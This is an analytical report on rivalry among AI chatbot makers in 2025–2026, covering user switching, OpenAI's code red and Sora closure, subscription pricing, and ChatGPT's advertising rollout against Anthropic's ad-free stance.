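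For four combinations of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, Apptopia also compared how much time people spent in their old app in the 30 days before and after they downloaded a second one. In three combinations, they spent more time in the old app after the download. In the fourth, ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT.

This comparison may hide some switching. People are more likely to download a second chatbot when their interest in AI is growing, and that interest would also increase their time in the old app. The analysis also measured time per daily user, which leaves out days when a person didn't open the app. Someone who went from using ChatGPT every day to twice a week could look unchanged if they spent as much time in it on those two days as before.

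Some people use several chatbots because they are looking for a replacement. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of 237 fairly tech-savvy people, found that Claude users who used more models tended to be less satisfied with Claude (a correlation of −0.39 among 45 people). It found no significant correlation for ChatGPT or Gemini. Of the 14 respondents who had made Claude their main tool after using another, 11 came from ChatGPT. That sample is tiny, and because ChatGPT has the most users, most switchers would come from it even if every chatbot lost people at the same rate.

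People also abandon chatbots. Grok's daily US users fell by 28.2% between April and June 2026, according to Apptopia, while frequent users became a larger share of those who remained. This suggests that casual users left first.

### Developers who pay for each use

Software developers have good reasons to switch more readily than consumers. They pay for each token, a unit of text usually a little shorter than a word, so a small saving adds up over millions of requests, while someone on a free plan saves no money by leaving. Developers can also run two models on the same tasks and compare the results. They can change models without opening an account with another company if they use OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers hundreds of models through one interface.

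Developers take up new models quickly. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues studied usage on OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud service in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025). None of the ten models that handled about 60% of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025 had existed that February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share at some point that year.

A new model often replaces an older one from the same company. Demirer and colleagues compared the 20 days before and after several launches, using the most popular existing models for comparison. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of OpenAI's and Google's models barely changed. xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 won a large share within a week in August 2025, helped by free access in a popular coding app, but use of its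 main rivals continued on previous trends. The method could miss some switching because the market is growing so fast that a model can lose customers and still process more tokens.

On Azure, the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% to almost 50% between mid-2023 and mid-2025. Most of these firms still used one model for over 90% of their tokens. Nearly all of Azure's widely used closed models came from OpenAI at the time, so many of the firms using two models may not have been using a rival's. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) provides better evidence that models from different companies are used together. It found that the coding apps Cline and Roo Code each sent work to models from Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. But that could reflect different preferences among an app's users rather than each user switching between models.

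*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, followed groups of users who started using a model in the same month. Most groups shrank quickly. Two of the most loyal were the users who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 and those who started with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June. About 40% of each group were still active in the fifth month. The study suggests that users stay with the first model that can handle a task they need, because they build their software around it. Some DeepSeek users left and came back, perhaps after trying alternatives. As with the launch data, a user who left one model may have moved to the same company's next one.

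*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, a student study by Lisk (2026), estimated that when a company's models in one category became 10% more expensive, their usage fell by only about 8%. Customers who switched mostly stayed within the same group, either open models, which anyone can download, or closed ones. A 10% price rise increased demand for the average product in the same group by about 1.3%, but for one in the other group by less than 0.1%. The 8% estimate depends heavily on an assumption about the size of the wider market, but the difference between switching within a group and switching across groups does not.

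Demirer and colleagues looked at companies that host the same open model at different prices. A 10% higher price was associated with about 11% lower usage, a surprisingly small drop given that customers can get the same model elsewhere. Differences in speed and reliability between hosts may be one reason.

MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* suggests that testing a new model may take more effort than it appears, or that developers have built their applications around the old one. A developer who has spent weeks adjusting instructions to suit one model may have to redo much of that work after switching. OpenRouter has no data on people who use the ChatGPT or Claude apps, and its customers do an unusual amount of programming and role-play. Its figures show that developers often change models, but not whether they switch AI companies more often than consumers do.

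### What keeps people where they are

Habit is one likely reason users stay. OpenAI found that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after joining ChatGPT than they had at first. They had also tried twice as many kinds of task, although this is a running total, which cannot fall. OpenAI used a 0.1% sample of accounts opened between 15 October 2025 and 1 May 2026 and recorded activity until the end of May, so only people who joined by the end of November could have reached six months.

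OpenAI excluded anyone who sent no messages for 28 days after opening an account, but did not say whether it counted people who quit later as sending zero. Leaving them out could make a fall in use look like a rise. Suppose four people each send ten messages a day, and six months later two send 15 and two have left. Use has risen by 50% among those who remain, but fallen by 25% across all four. Even if OpenAI's 50% figure includes people who left, ChatGPT improved over the same period, so habit may not be the only cause of the rise.

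Stored memory also makes leaving less attractive. A chatbot that has stored details of someone's job, preferences and unfinished projects can give more useful answers than one without them. A person who has let an agent such as OpenAI's Dots use their email and calendar would also have to set up that access again with another company. At work, the employer may choose the chatbot. An employee with a company ChatGPT account might prefer Claude but be allowed to use it only at home, and would then be counted in the figures as a user of both.

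Anthropic has tried to make switching easier with a tool that imports what another assistant has stored about a user into Claude. Lee mentions the tool's recent release in connection with Claude's revenue from app subscriptions, which rose 28% on 27 February and another 25% the next day. There are no figures for how many of those subscribers used the tool, so its effect can't be separated from that of the publicity around the Pentagon dispute. Importing memory doesn't transfer connected accounts or change an employer's contract. It may also encourage people to keep both chatbots, since they don't have to give the second one all the same information again.

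## What do companies change when a rival pulls ahead?

A rival's launch can change a company's plans even when the company loses few users. OpenAI postponed its advertising business in December 2025 while ChatGPT was still growing, and less than four months later it announced that it would shut down its video app. Both times, its executives told staff that competitors were a reason. But OpenAI was also short of computing power and losing money, so competition may not explain both decisions equally well.

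Most of the well-documented cases come from OpenAI, whose memos often leak and whose executives give long interviews. OpenAI may therefore seem more easily alarmed by rivals than companies that keep their internal discussions private.

### DeepSeek and o3-mini, January 2025

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could use for free. Reasoning models work through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI already had one, o1, but not in the free version of ChatGPT. On 31 January, OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller and cheaper reasoning model. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases o3-mini reasoning model following DeepSeek frenzy* (2025), this was the first time free ChatGPT users could use a reasoning model.

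OpenAI released o3-mini earlier than planned because of DeepSeek's R1, according to a Wired report cited in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes its o3-mini reasoning model generally available* (2025), but it is unclear how much earlier. OpenAI had already announced o3-mini in December, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI releases cheaper model in wake of DeepSeek*, so it did not create the model in response to DeepSeek. The other dates in the table come mainly from TweakTown's *OpenAI CEO confirms latest AI model is now free for the public* and the technology site BGR.

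| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | OpenAI announces o3 and o3-mini |
| 17 January 2025 | Altman says a version of o3-mini is final |
| 20 January | DeepSeek releases R1 |
| 23 January | Altman promises o3-mini to free users |
| 26 January | Altman promises subscribers 100 o3-mini queries a day |
| 27 January | American technology shares fall on the news about DeepSeek |
| 31 January | OpenAI releases o3-mini and gives subscribers 150 queries a day |

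The model was essentially finished before R1 came out, so DeepSeek could have affected only when OpenAI released the model and on what terms. Altman promised it to free users before the market fell, but three days after R1's release, so he may already have been reacting to R1. The higher query limit for subscribers is slightly better evidence of a reaction, because OpenAI raised it by half in the five days when DeepSeek was getting the most attention. However, OpenAI may just have found that it could handle more queries than it had expected.

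DeepSeek also let anyone download R1, while OpenAI did not offer its leading models for download. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, now thought the company needed a different strategy on open models. He said this on the record just after a rival's success, but he was stating an intention, and OpenAI did not change a product that day.

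*Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) reports that OpenAI had also declared a code red over DeepSeek and another over Claude. Much more is known about the one that followed Gemini 3.

### The code red of December 2025

Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff on Monday 1 December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3. The week before, he had warned them to expect "rough vibes" because of Google's resurgence, Goldman reports. In the new memo, he called for improvements to ChatGPT's personalisation, speed, reliability and range of topics, according to Capacity's *OpenAI declares ‘Code Red’ as Altman halts projects to refocus on ChatGPT* (2025), which cites *The Wall Street Journal*. American Bazaar reports that he put on hold advertising, AI shopping agents and Pulse, a feature that suggests things each day that a user might find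 interesting.

The main points of the memo are about as certain as a leak can be. The Information reported on it first, and the *Journal* also obtained it, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s ‘Code Red’ Crisis Memo Teases New Model and Ads in ChatGPT*. People familiar with the matter also described it to Bloomberg for *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). OpenAI's executives then discussed the code red in public.

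ChatGPT's audience figures gave little reason to declare an emergency. Kahn and colleagues cite preliminary Similarweb estimates that visits to ChatGPT's website fell from about 6 billion in October to 5.84 billion in November, while Gemini's rose 14% to 1.35 billion. But November is a day shorter than October, which alone would reduce visits by about 3%, enough to explain most or all of ChatGPT's drop.

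Altman was probably more worried about what might happen next. Someone briefed on OpenAI's thinking told Kahn and colleagues that Altman sees a new competitor as something like a pandemic, which a company has to fight before it spreads. A former OpenAI researcher told them that if Google's models became better than OpenAI's, OpenAI could lose the developers who pay to use its models in their own software. Google might also make Gemini completely free, which would threaten ChatGPT's subscriptions.

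OpenAI released GPT-5.2 the following week, as promised in the memo, and a new image model on 16 December. The company almost certainly started work on both before the memo. Fidji Simo, then the head of OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that GPT-5.2 had been in development for months and that its timing was not directly related to the code red, though the extra resources had helped.

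Executives have reason to stress a rival's strength to staff, to motivate them, and to tell reporters that a launch was planned all along. Simo's account is still believable, because OpenAI could hardly have trained and tested a new model in ten days.

OpenAI's delay of advertising is better evidence that competition changed its priorities. According to Kahn and colleagues, the company was counting on advertising and online shopping to help it break even by 2030. Altman postponed those projects to improve a chatbot that most people used for free, whereas a company worried mainly about its losses would have hurried them.

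Gemini 3 may also have given him a chance to deal with an older problem, a lack of focus. In *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says ‘code red’ will force the company to focus*, Nolan (2025) reports that Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer at the time, described code reds as a common way for businesses to sharpen their focus and said it was "quite refreshing" for a company "doing a bazillion things". An OpenAI employee told Kahn and colleagues that other projects had begun to distract people from ChatGPT.

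OpenAI planned to end the code red in late January, after eight weeks, with another big product release. The code red had presumably ended by mid-March, when Simo told staff that they were "acting as if it's a code red" and that declaring one for everything made little sense (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Shelving Side Projects to Focus on Key Business*).

OpenAI's delay to advertising lasted less than four months and may have been much shorter. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* reports that OpenAI was testing advertisements in ChatGPT by 24 March. It is hard for outsiders to compare the actual launch dates with the original plans because, as Gizmodo notes, OpenAI had not yet announced some of the projects it delayed.

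The effect on research may have lasted longer. *“Code Red” memo triggers strategic reorganization at OpenAI* (Gülen, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* report, based on conversations with ten current and former employees, that OpenAI was moving resources from long-term research to ChatGPT. Jerry Tworek, a vice president who had led the development of o1, left in January after OpenAI repeatedly refused his requests for more resources. He wanted to work on models that keep learning without forgetting what they already know.

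However, American Bazaar reports that Tworek also disagreed with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who thought the company's existing kind of model was more promising. They could have disagreed about this without any pressure from Google. Competition probably made it harder for Tworek to get his way, because his project needed resources that OpenAI wanted for ChatGPT.

### The end of Sora, March 2026

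By March 2026 OpenAI was more worried about Anthropic. Claude Code had become popular with programmers, and Anthropic had followed it with Cowork, an agent for other kinds of office work. Kahn and colleagues had already reported an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic had 40% of the business market and OpenAI had 27%. OpenAI disputed the estimate and pointed out that Menlo had invested in Anthropic.

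At a company-wide meeting, Simo called Anthropic's success a "wake-up call" and said, "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests." Quartz's *OpenAI is refocusing on coding tools and enterprise customers* reports that Altman and Mark Chen, the chief research officer, were deciding which projects mattered less. PYMNTS and Quartz both rely on *The Wall Street Journal*, which saw Simo's remarks. The Journal's account is strong evidence of what she told staff, but she was trying to persuade them to accept cuts.

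On 24 March OpenAI announced that it would shut down Sora, an app for making and sharing AI-generated videos that it had launched the previous September. It also gave up on having ChatGPT handle purchases and decided to concentrate on helping people browse products. Only days earlier, according to Quartz's report on the meeting, OpenAI had planned to move video generation into ChatGPT, but it now said that ChatGPT wouldn't offer it either.

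OpenAI's work on coding tools had started well before the meeting. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman, the company's president and co-founder, told Kantrowitz that it had become "very serious" about the usability of its coding tools around the middle of 2025. OpenAI had released a desktop app for Codex on 2 February, which Fortune (2026) described as an apparent attempt to strengthen its position with developers. Anthropic's success in early 2026 therefore can't have caused the shift to coding, though it may well have persuaded OpenAI to give up other things to focus on coding.

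Brockman gave Kantrowitz a different reason for dropping Sora. He said OpenAI didn't have enough computing power even for its two highest priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that can solve hard problems. Sora's models also used different technology from the GPT models behind ChatGPT, so OpenAI would have had to develop both. It kept ChatGPT's image generator, which was very popular and used the GPT technology. It also continued some of the Sora researchers' work for use in robotics.

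Brockman was speaking publicly and said a company should never "fixate" on its competitors. But his explanation fits what staff told the *Journal* about computing power shifting unpredictably between teams. It also explains why OpenAI treated images and videos so differently, which a general wish to catch up with Anthropic would not explain.

Sora also struggled to keep users after reaching the top of Apple's App Store, according to Quartz. OpenAI would have found it much harder to justify closing Sora if the app had been a lasting success. Weak demand probably explains the change to shopping even better. eWeek's *OpenAI Cleaned House and Threw Out Sora, Disney, and More* reports that users had largely ignored Instant Checkout, the feature for buying things inside ChatGPT. Anthropic was winning customers with coding and office tools, so its success does little to explain why OpenAI would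 abandon a checkout button.

OpenAI also had financial reasons to cut projects. Futurism's *Code Crimson* points to losses of billions of dollars a month. Axios and eWeek both interpret the closures as preparation for a share sale, and Axios adds that Sora exposed the company to copyright claims and complaints about fake videos of famous people. These motives are plausible, but they are the journalists' interpretations. At the time of Simo's speech, OpenAI still planned to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030, and by August the planned figure was about $750 billion. The two figures may not cover quite the same things, but they suggest that OpenAI was moving resources between projects more than it was reducing its spending.

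OpenAI kept Sora running through its December code red over Google, during which it announced a partnership to bring Disney characters to its products and a $1 billion investment from Disney. It closed Sora three months later, when Anthropic was its main concern and Sora's audience had shrunk further.

Competition from Google was, if anything, a reason to keep Sora. Google and xAI continued to develop video models, according to The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora*, and by the autumn OpenAI planned to bring Sora back. Scarce computing power seems to best explain why OpenAI had to drop something in March, and Anthropic's success helps explain why OpenAI protected its work on coding. Sora might have lasted longer without competition from Anthropic, but it would still have been an expensive app that was losing its audience.

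### What OpenAI says it got wrong

Altman was more open about OpenAI's problems that summer. Heath interviewed the company's leaders at length for *Time* in *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (2026). According to eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026), Altman told him that OpenAI "clearly had some missteps". He said the company had fallen behind where it wanted to be in its products and pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a vast amount of text.

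The admission about pretraining supports a rumour, which Kahn and colleagues reported in December, that many of OpenAI's large training runs in 2025 had produced models no better than earlier ones. If the rumour is true, OpenAI couldn't solve part of the problem behind the code red by moving people to ChatGPT for eight weeks.

*OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026), a summary of Heath's article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes the product mistakes more fully. OpenAI's models did well on coding benchmarks, but the company gave too little attention to what programmers needed in practice, such as resuming an interrupted task or working with many files. ChatGPT's success had also encouraged it to make entertaining products, and Altman conceded that the company had tried to do too much at once. Brockman had made a similar point about coding to Kantrowitz in the spring, saying that OpenAI's models could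 win programming competitions but had not learned to handle the messy code that companies use.

By August, Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) was more than $65 billion, compared with about $40 billion for OpenAI. OpenAI responded by merging the product and computing teams for ChatGPT and Codex and beginning to wind down the Disney partnership and its web browser, Atlas. It also used Codex's ability to carry out tasks in ChatGPT Work. In July, the Codex desktop app became the new ChatGPT desktop app, according to 新浪科技's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026).

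The new strategy seems to have brought in users. Codex had more than 5 million weekly users in June, 新浪科技 reports, and by October Codex and ChatGPT Work together had more than 40 million. That is about one for every 30 weekly ChatGPT users, but Codex and Work users are more likely to be paying customers. In July, OpenAI earned more from businesses than from consumers for the first time, months before it had expected the two to be equal.

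Altman's admissions are credible because they don't flatter him. They also suit a company that hopes to sell shares, since investors may prefer to hear that it is correcting its mistakes. According to 凤凰网, Heath spent two weeks at OpenAI's headquarters and spoke to more than 20 people, including competitors, so the article doesn't depend on Altman alone.

凤凰网 also questions how much OpenAI has narrowed its ambitions. The company is still investing in chips, data centres, personal devices and humanoid robots, and it may start selling computing power to other firms. It is developing fewer separate apps but entering more kinds of business. Pressure from Anthropic can explain OpenAI's work on coding, but it hardly explains the investment in robots.

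### Grok Bot, Muse and Dots, September 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI was developing features to counter SpaceX's Grok Bot and considering a response to Meta's Muse, according to The Information's *OpenAI Develops Features to Counter Grok Bot, Mulls Response to Meta’s Muse*. SpaceX and Meta had both launched personal agents that could carry out multi-step tasks. OpenAI introduced Dots on 29 September at its annual developer event, along with more than 20 other products.

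Dots can keep track of a project or prepare for an appointment using the user's connected apps, and they contact the user only when something needs attention. Oreskovic reports that they ask for permission before changing a password, installing software or permanently deleting data. At first OpenAI included one Dot with its ChatGPT Pro and Business Premium plans, and said it would sell additional ones later.

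Dots launched so quickly that OpenAI is unlikely to have developed it entirely in response to Muse. AI coding tools have sped up software development, but an agent that can use someone's email and other accounts also needs a lot of testing. OpenAI had already been working towards such a product. It released an agent called Operator in January 2025, and in February 2026 it hired Peter Steinberger, the creator of the agent OpenClaw. That spring, Brockman described a personal assistant as one of the company's two top priorities.

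Muse more likely influenced when OpenAI launched Dots and which features it included. Even that is partly inferred from the timing, though The Information's report shows that OpenAI was thinking about Muse shortly before the launch.

By concentrating on Google during the code red, OpenAI may have lost time in the market that SpaceX and Meta entered later. Altman's memo told staff to delay work on AI agents as well as advertising, Bloomberg reported, and Pulse was meant to become a kind of personal assistant. The effect was probably small, because the code red was supposed to last only eight weeks and Muse came out about nine months after it began.

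### How the other companies have reacted

Google probably reorganised itself more than any other company. After its own code red over ChatGPT, it merged its two main AI research groups, DeepMind and Google Brain, in 2023 and put Demis Hassabis in charge. Kahn and colleagues present the merger as part of Google's response to ChatGPT, but combining two large groups that did similar research would have made sense anyway. They cite media reports that Sergey Brin, a Google co-founder who had stepped back from daily work in 2019, returned full-time, helped with technical work and urged staff to work longer hours.

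Google took about a year after ChatGPT's release to produce a Gemini model that matched ChatGPT on a series of benchmarks. OpenAI started working seriously on its coding tools in mid-2025, and Brockman said the following spring that the company had caught up. A company can change a usage limit or postpone a project within days, but it seems to need most of a year to correct a real weakness in its products. Most products that a company releases a week or two after a rival's launch were therefore already in development.

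Meta reacted partly by hiring, and set up Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data company Scale AI. According to Goldman, by December 2025 dozens of leading OpenAI researchers had left for this lab or for Thinking Machines, a company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. It isn't clear which rival product, if any, prompted Meta to create the lab.

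Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also has a history of emergency responses. When Google launched a social network more than a decade ago, he put Facebook into "lockdown", and staff worked very long hours among posters of Roman battle cries. Kahn and colleagues suggest that Altman has this example, among others, in mind when he declares a code red. Google's social network eventually failed, but it might have failed even without the lockdown.

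xAI's motives are the hardest to establish. With Grok Bot it entered a market that OpenAI had helped to create, since The Information credits OpenAI with pioneering AI that can operate web browsers and other applications for people. xAI didn't follow OpenAI out of video, however. Both choices are compatible with a company that watches its rivals closely, or with one that was carrying out its own plans.

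In February 2026, when OpenAI was preparing to put advertisements in ChatGPT, Anthropic ran advertisements attacking the idea. StationLM, summarizing an interview with Altman, mentions criticism of the campaign as deceptive marketing. The campaign is unusually clear evidence of a company reacting to a rival, because it was about the rival's decision. Anthropic didn't have to change Claude for it, since Claude had no advertisements.

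## How does rivalry affect prices, free access and advertising?

Every chatbot answer uses computing power, and most users pay nothing. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $20 billion and its computing costs at more than $9 billion. That is about $11 in computing for each of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT weekly that October. A free user probably cost less, because the total also covered training new models and serving paying customers. But free users brought in no money, so rapid growth in ChatGPT's use could add to OpenAI's losses.

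Google can bear such costs more easily. Its parent company, Alphabet, took in $127.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Li (2026) in *Alphabet reports Q3 2026 revenue of $127.6 billion*. That was more than six times OpenAI's revenue for all of 2025. In late 2025, OpenAI expected to need roughly $200 billion in annual revenue to make a profit in 2030, according to the advertising news site PPC Land. Google and Meta can pay for a free chatbot with earnings from their other businesses, while OpenAI has to keep raising money from investors.

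### Cheaper plans and smaller free allowances

OpenAI's clearest price move was ChatGPT Go, a plan that costs less than its other subscriptions. OpenAI first tried Go in India in August 2025 at ₹399 a month, which was under $5 at the time, according to the software developer and blogger Willison (2026). By January 2026 Go was on sale in 171 countries. On 16 January OpenAI launched it in the United States at $8 a month and extended it to everywhere else ChatGPT is available, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). Go subscribers get more messages, images, file uploads and memory than free users.

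ChatGPT Go is weak evidence that rivals forced OpenAI to charge less. Even a company with no competitors has a reason to sell a cheap, limited plan, because it brings in people who would never pay full price. A price cut on an existing plan would be stronger evidence, but OpenAI added Go alongside its more expensive plans.

Free users have gained from some launches. OpenAI gave them a reasoning model 11 days after DeepSeek released R1, and Google let anyone make up to 100 images a day with Nano Banana. But Rijo reports that on 9 October 2026 Google removed the Flash and Pro models from free Gemini accounts, leaving only Flash-Lite, and gave no reason. Four days later it released Gemini 4 Argon, which consumers can use only if they pay.

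A former OpenAI researcher had feared that Google would make Gemini completely free. Google could probably have afforded to, but it limited free access just as the app passed a billion monthly users. Alphabet's shared AI research costs had risen by 71% in a year to $7.7 billion a quarter, so Google may have decided that it was giving away too much.

Spending on AI apps doesn't suggest that they are getting cheaper to use, either. Sensor Tower estimated that people would spend more than $4.2 billion in them in the first half of 2026, up from $1.83 billion a year earlier, according to IT之家. Divided by its estimates of the time people spend in the apps, that is about 11.7 cents an hour, up from 10.6 cents. The price of an answer of the same quality could still have fallen, because the apps improved over that year and more people may have chosen expensive plans.

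### How many users pay?

Sensor Tower estimates that 13% of Claude's users pay, the highest proportion of any chatbot. IT之家 gives this figure straight after describing American users, so it may not apply worldwide. If it does, about 32 million of Claude's 245 million monthly users were paying in May 2026, which is fairly close to the 40 million smaller customers in Sacra's later summary of Anthropic's figures.

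ChatGPT had 50 million consumer subscribers early in the year, only about 5% of the monthly users Sensor Tower estimated it had in May. Alphabet's October results don't include the number of people who pay for its AI plans, so Gemini can't be compared.

Claude's high proportion of paying users may reflect who uses it rather than Anthropic's skill at persuading people to pay. Many Claude users are programmers and office workers who can earn back the cost of a subscription. ChatGPT has more paying users in total, but it also has far more casual users, who lower its percentage.

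### Advertising comes to ChatGPT

In May 2024 Altman called combining advertisements with AI answers "dystopian" and described advertising as a "last resort", according to the marketing news site Storyboard18. Twenty months later he confirmed that ChatGPT would carry ads, citing the huge cost of running AI and the many people who would rather not pay. Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, argued that the company's mission was for the benefit of humanity, "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay", as quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026).

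OpenAI paused its advertising plans during the code red of December 2025, but its ad business grew quickly once it started. The dates and amounts below come from OpenAI's announcements, including *การทดสอบโฆษณาใน ChatGPT* (2026), and from reports by The Information, *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*, and EconoTimes, *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

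| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 January | OpenAI announces a test in the United States |
| 9 February | The test begins on the Free and Go plans |
| 26 March | OpenAI plans pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand |
| 31 March | OpenAI reports that annualised revenue passed $100 million in under six weeks |
| 7 May | OpenAI plans pilots in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea |
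| 31 August | OpenAI reports $1 billion in annualised revenue, less than 200 days after launch |
| 21 October | OpenAI reports more than 100,000 advertisers and ads in 83 countries |
| Early December | Friar reports $3 billion in annualised revenue, up from $2 billion before the holidays |

Friar's latest figure followed Cyber Monday, one of the busiest shopping days of the year, so the $2 billion rate is probably a better guide to an ordinary month. Even at $3 billion, advertising would bring in only about $2.50 a year for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, compared with the $96 a year that a Go subscriber pays. OpenAI will need to show more ads or charge more for them if advertising is to cover the cost of free use.

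At first OpenAI charged about $60 for every thousand times an ad appeared, according to PPC Land. At that price, a person has to see about 42 ads a year to bring in $2.50. In most campaigns, advertisers now pay for clicks or for results such as purchases, which gives OpenAI a reason to choose ads that people are likely to act on.

OpenAI also needs to impress investors. In *Comparing OpenAI's Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth*, Battelle (2026) calls the August announcement "thirsty" and thinks OpenAI hopes to repeat Google's rise.

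### The rules for ads and answers

OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and that it always labels ads and keeps them separate from the answers. It says it doesn't sell users' data or show their conversations to advertisers, who receive only totals such as the number of views and clicks. Users can turn off personalisation. OpenAI also says that it doesn't optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and puts users' trust ahead of revenue.

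The test excluded users who said they were under 18 and those OpenAI's systems predicted were under 18. It also kept ads away from sensitive subjects such as health and politics. People on the free plan could turn off ads if they accepted fewer messages a day, while the Plus, Pro and business plans had no ads. OpenAI promised to always offer a plan without ads, but *ChatGPT Shows Ads* points out that the company did not rule out putting them in other paid plans.

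According to PPC Land, the promise about answers mattered because of reports in December that OpenAI's models might favour sponsored content. An outsider could look for such favouritism by asking the same questions from many accounts, some with ads and some without, and comparing the recommendations. OpenAI's announcements state the promise but don't include results from such a test.

OpenAI has kept the same rule about answers while expanding the advertising around them. In January, it described ads at the bottom of an answer, matched to the current conversation. When the test began in February, OpenAI also used past chats and a person's earlier responses to ads to choose which ads to show. By October, it was testing ads that appear while ChatGPT prepares an answer, according to Schoon (2026) in *ChatGPT is adding new ads*.

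That month OpenAI also explained how it selects ads. A specially built language model infers what a person wants from several messages, and advertisers then bid in an auction for the ad slot (Osmundson, 2026, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*). OpenAI's August announcement also mentions future "more native" ways for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT. The phrase is vague, but advertisers usually call an ad native when it looks like the material around it, and such ads would be harder to keep clearly separate from answers.

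### Claude without advertising

Anthropic announced on 4 February that Claude would remain free of ads, five days before OpenAI began testing them. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* gives the example of someone who has trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would look for the most likely cause, such as stress or habits, while one that earned money from ads would also have a reason to look for something to sell. The person might not be able to tell whether a recommendation was meant to help them or to sell something.

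OpenAI's rules address this problem by forbidding ads from changing answers. But Anthropic also objects to separate, labelled ads, because they give a company an incentive to keep people in conversation even when a short answer would help them more. It also argues, based on the history of other products, that advertising tends to expand once revenue targets depend on it. Changes in the number and kinds of ads in ChatGPT since February fit that prediction, but they don't show that any answer has changed.

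According to PPC Land, Anthropic spent millions of dollars on a campaign against ads in ChatGPT, timed for the Super Bowl. OpenAI still began testing ads on 9 February and repeated its January promise about answers.

Refusing ads costs Anthropic little. If Claude's 245 million monthly users each brought in $2.50 a year, the total would be about $600 million, less than 1% of the company's annualised revenue in August. Large customers supply most of that revenue, and some may prefer a company that doesn't sell ads. Anthropic acknowledges that its choice has drawbacks and says it may offer cheaper plans or regional prices. It hasn't ruled out ads, but promises to explain its reasons if it changes its mind.

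### Google, Meta and xAI

Google advertising executive Dan Taylor said in December 2025 that the company had no plans for ads in the Gemini app. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said the same in January 2026. "Maybe they feel they need to make more revenue," Hassabis said of OpenAI, as quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Still Not Coming To Gemini (Post ChatGPT Ads Announcement)* (2026).

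Google was already selling ads alongside AI answers in its search engine, having introduced them in October 2024 in AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results. Search Engine Journal quoted Hassabis as saying that search was different because "we know what your intent is basically". Sood (2026) reports in *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* that in October 2026 Google extended ads in AI Mode to ten more countries and began showing them after follow-up questions in the United States. A search with several follow-up questions is much like a conversation with a chatbot, so the distinction Hassabis drew has become harder to make.

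By December Google DeepMind was hiring an engineering director to develop ads for the Gemini app itself. The job description mentions using several messages in a chat to choose relevant ads, much as ChatGPT does. Google later made the job title less explicit but left the advertising work in the description (Horne, 2026, *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context*).

OpenAI's success may have encouraged Google to reconsider, but this is an inference from the timing. Dergarabedian (2026), in *Google planea anuncios en Gemini con datos de chats*, gives a different reason, a slowdown in Google's existing advertising business. Google could also still drop the plan, since a job listing doesn't commit it to a launch.

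Meta has less need to put ads in its assistant's conversations because most people reach Meta AI through apps that already earn money from advertising. The assistant can cover its costs by keeping people in those apps. xAI's parent company, SpaceX, also sells ads on X.

### Does competition protect users?

Competition should limit advertising if people leave a chatbot that shows too many ads. They don't have to close their accounts, since someone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini can ask Gemini more often. OpenAI's decision to postpone ads during the code red fits this explanation.

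There is little public evidence of how users have reacted since. In March, less than seven weeks into the test, OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said that people rarely dismissed ads, but it gave no numbers. Few dismissals could also mean that people were ignoring the ads. In late August some advertising agencies complained that ChatGPT ads were not producing results, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026), which would make sense if many users were ignoring them.

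The number of advertisers still rose, from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October, and annualised revenue doubled between August and the start of the holidays. By those figures, the average advertiser's annual spending fell from about $50,000 to $20,000, probably because many of the newcomers were small businesses trying ads on ChatGPT for the first time.

ChatGPT's worldwide audience also grew after the ads arrived. In the United States, where the ads began, ChatGPT's share of prompts fell sharply between January and June, but during the same months Gemini was improving and the Pentagon dispute was drawing people to Claude. To isolate the effect of the ads, OpenAI would have to compare similar users who did and did not see them.

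Competition can also make advertising more attractive. A developer that gives away expensive answers to keep up with its rivals needs another source of income, and OpenAI can't draw on revenue from a search engine as Google can. But a chatbot company without rivals might well sell ads too, and it could show more of them before people left. Rivalry therefore explains OpenAI's need for money better than its choice of advertising.

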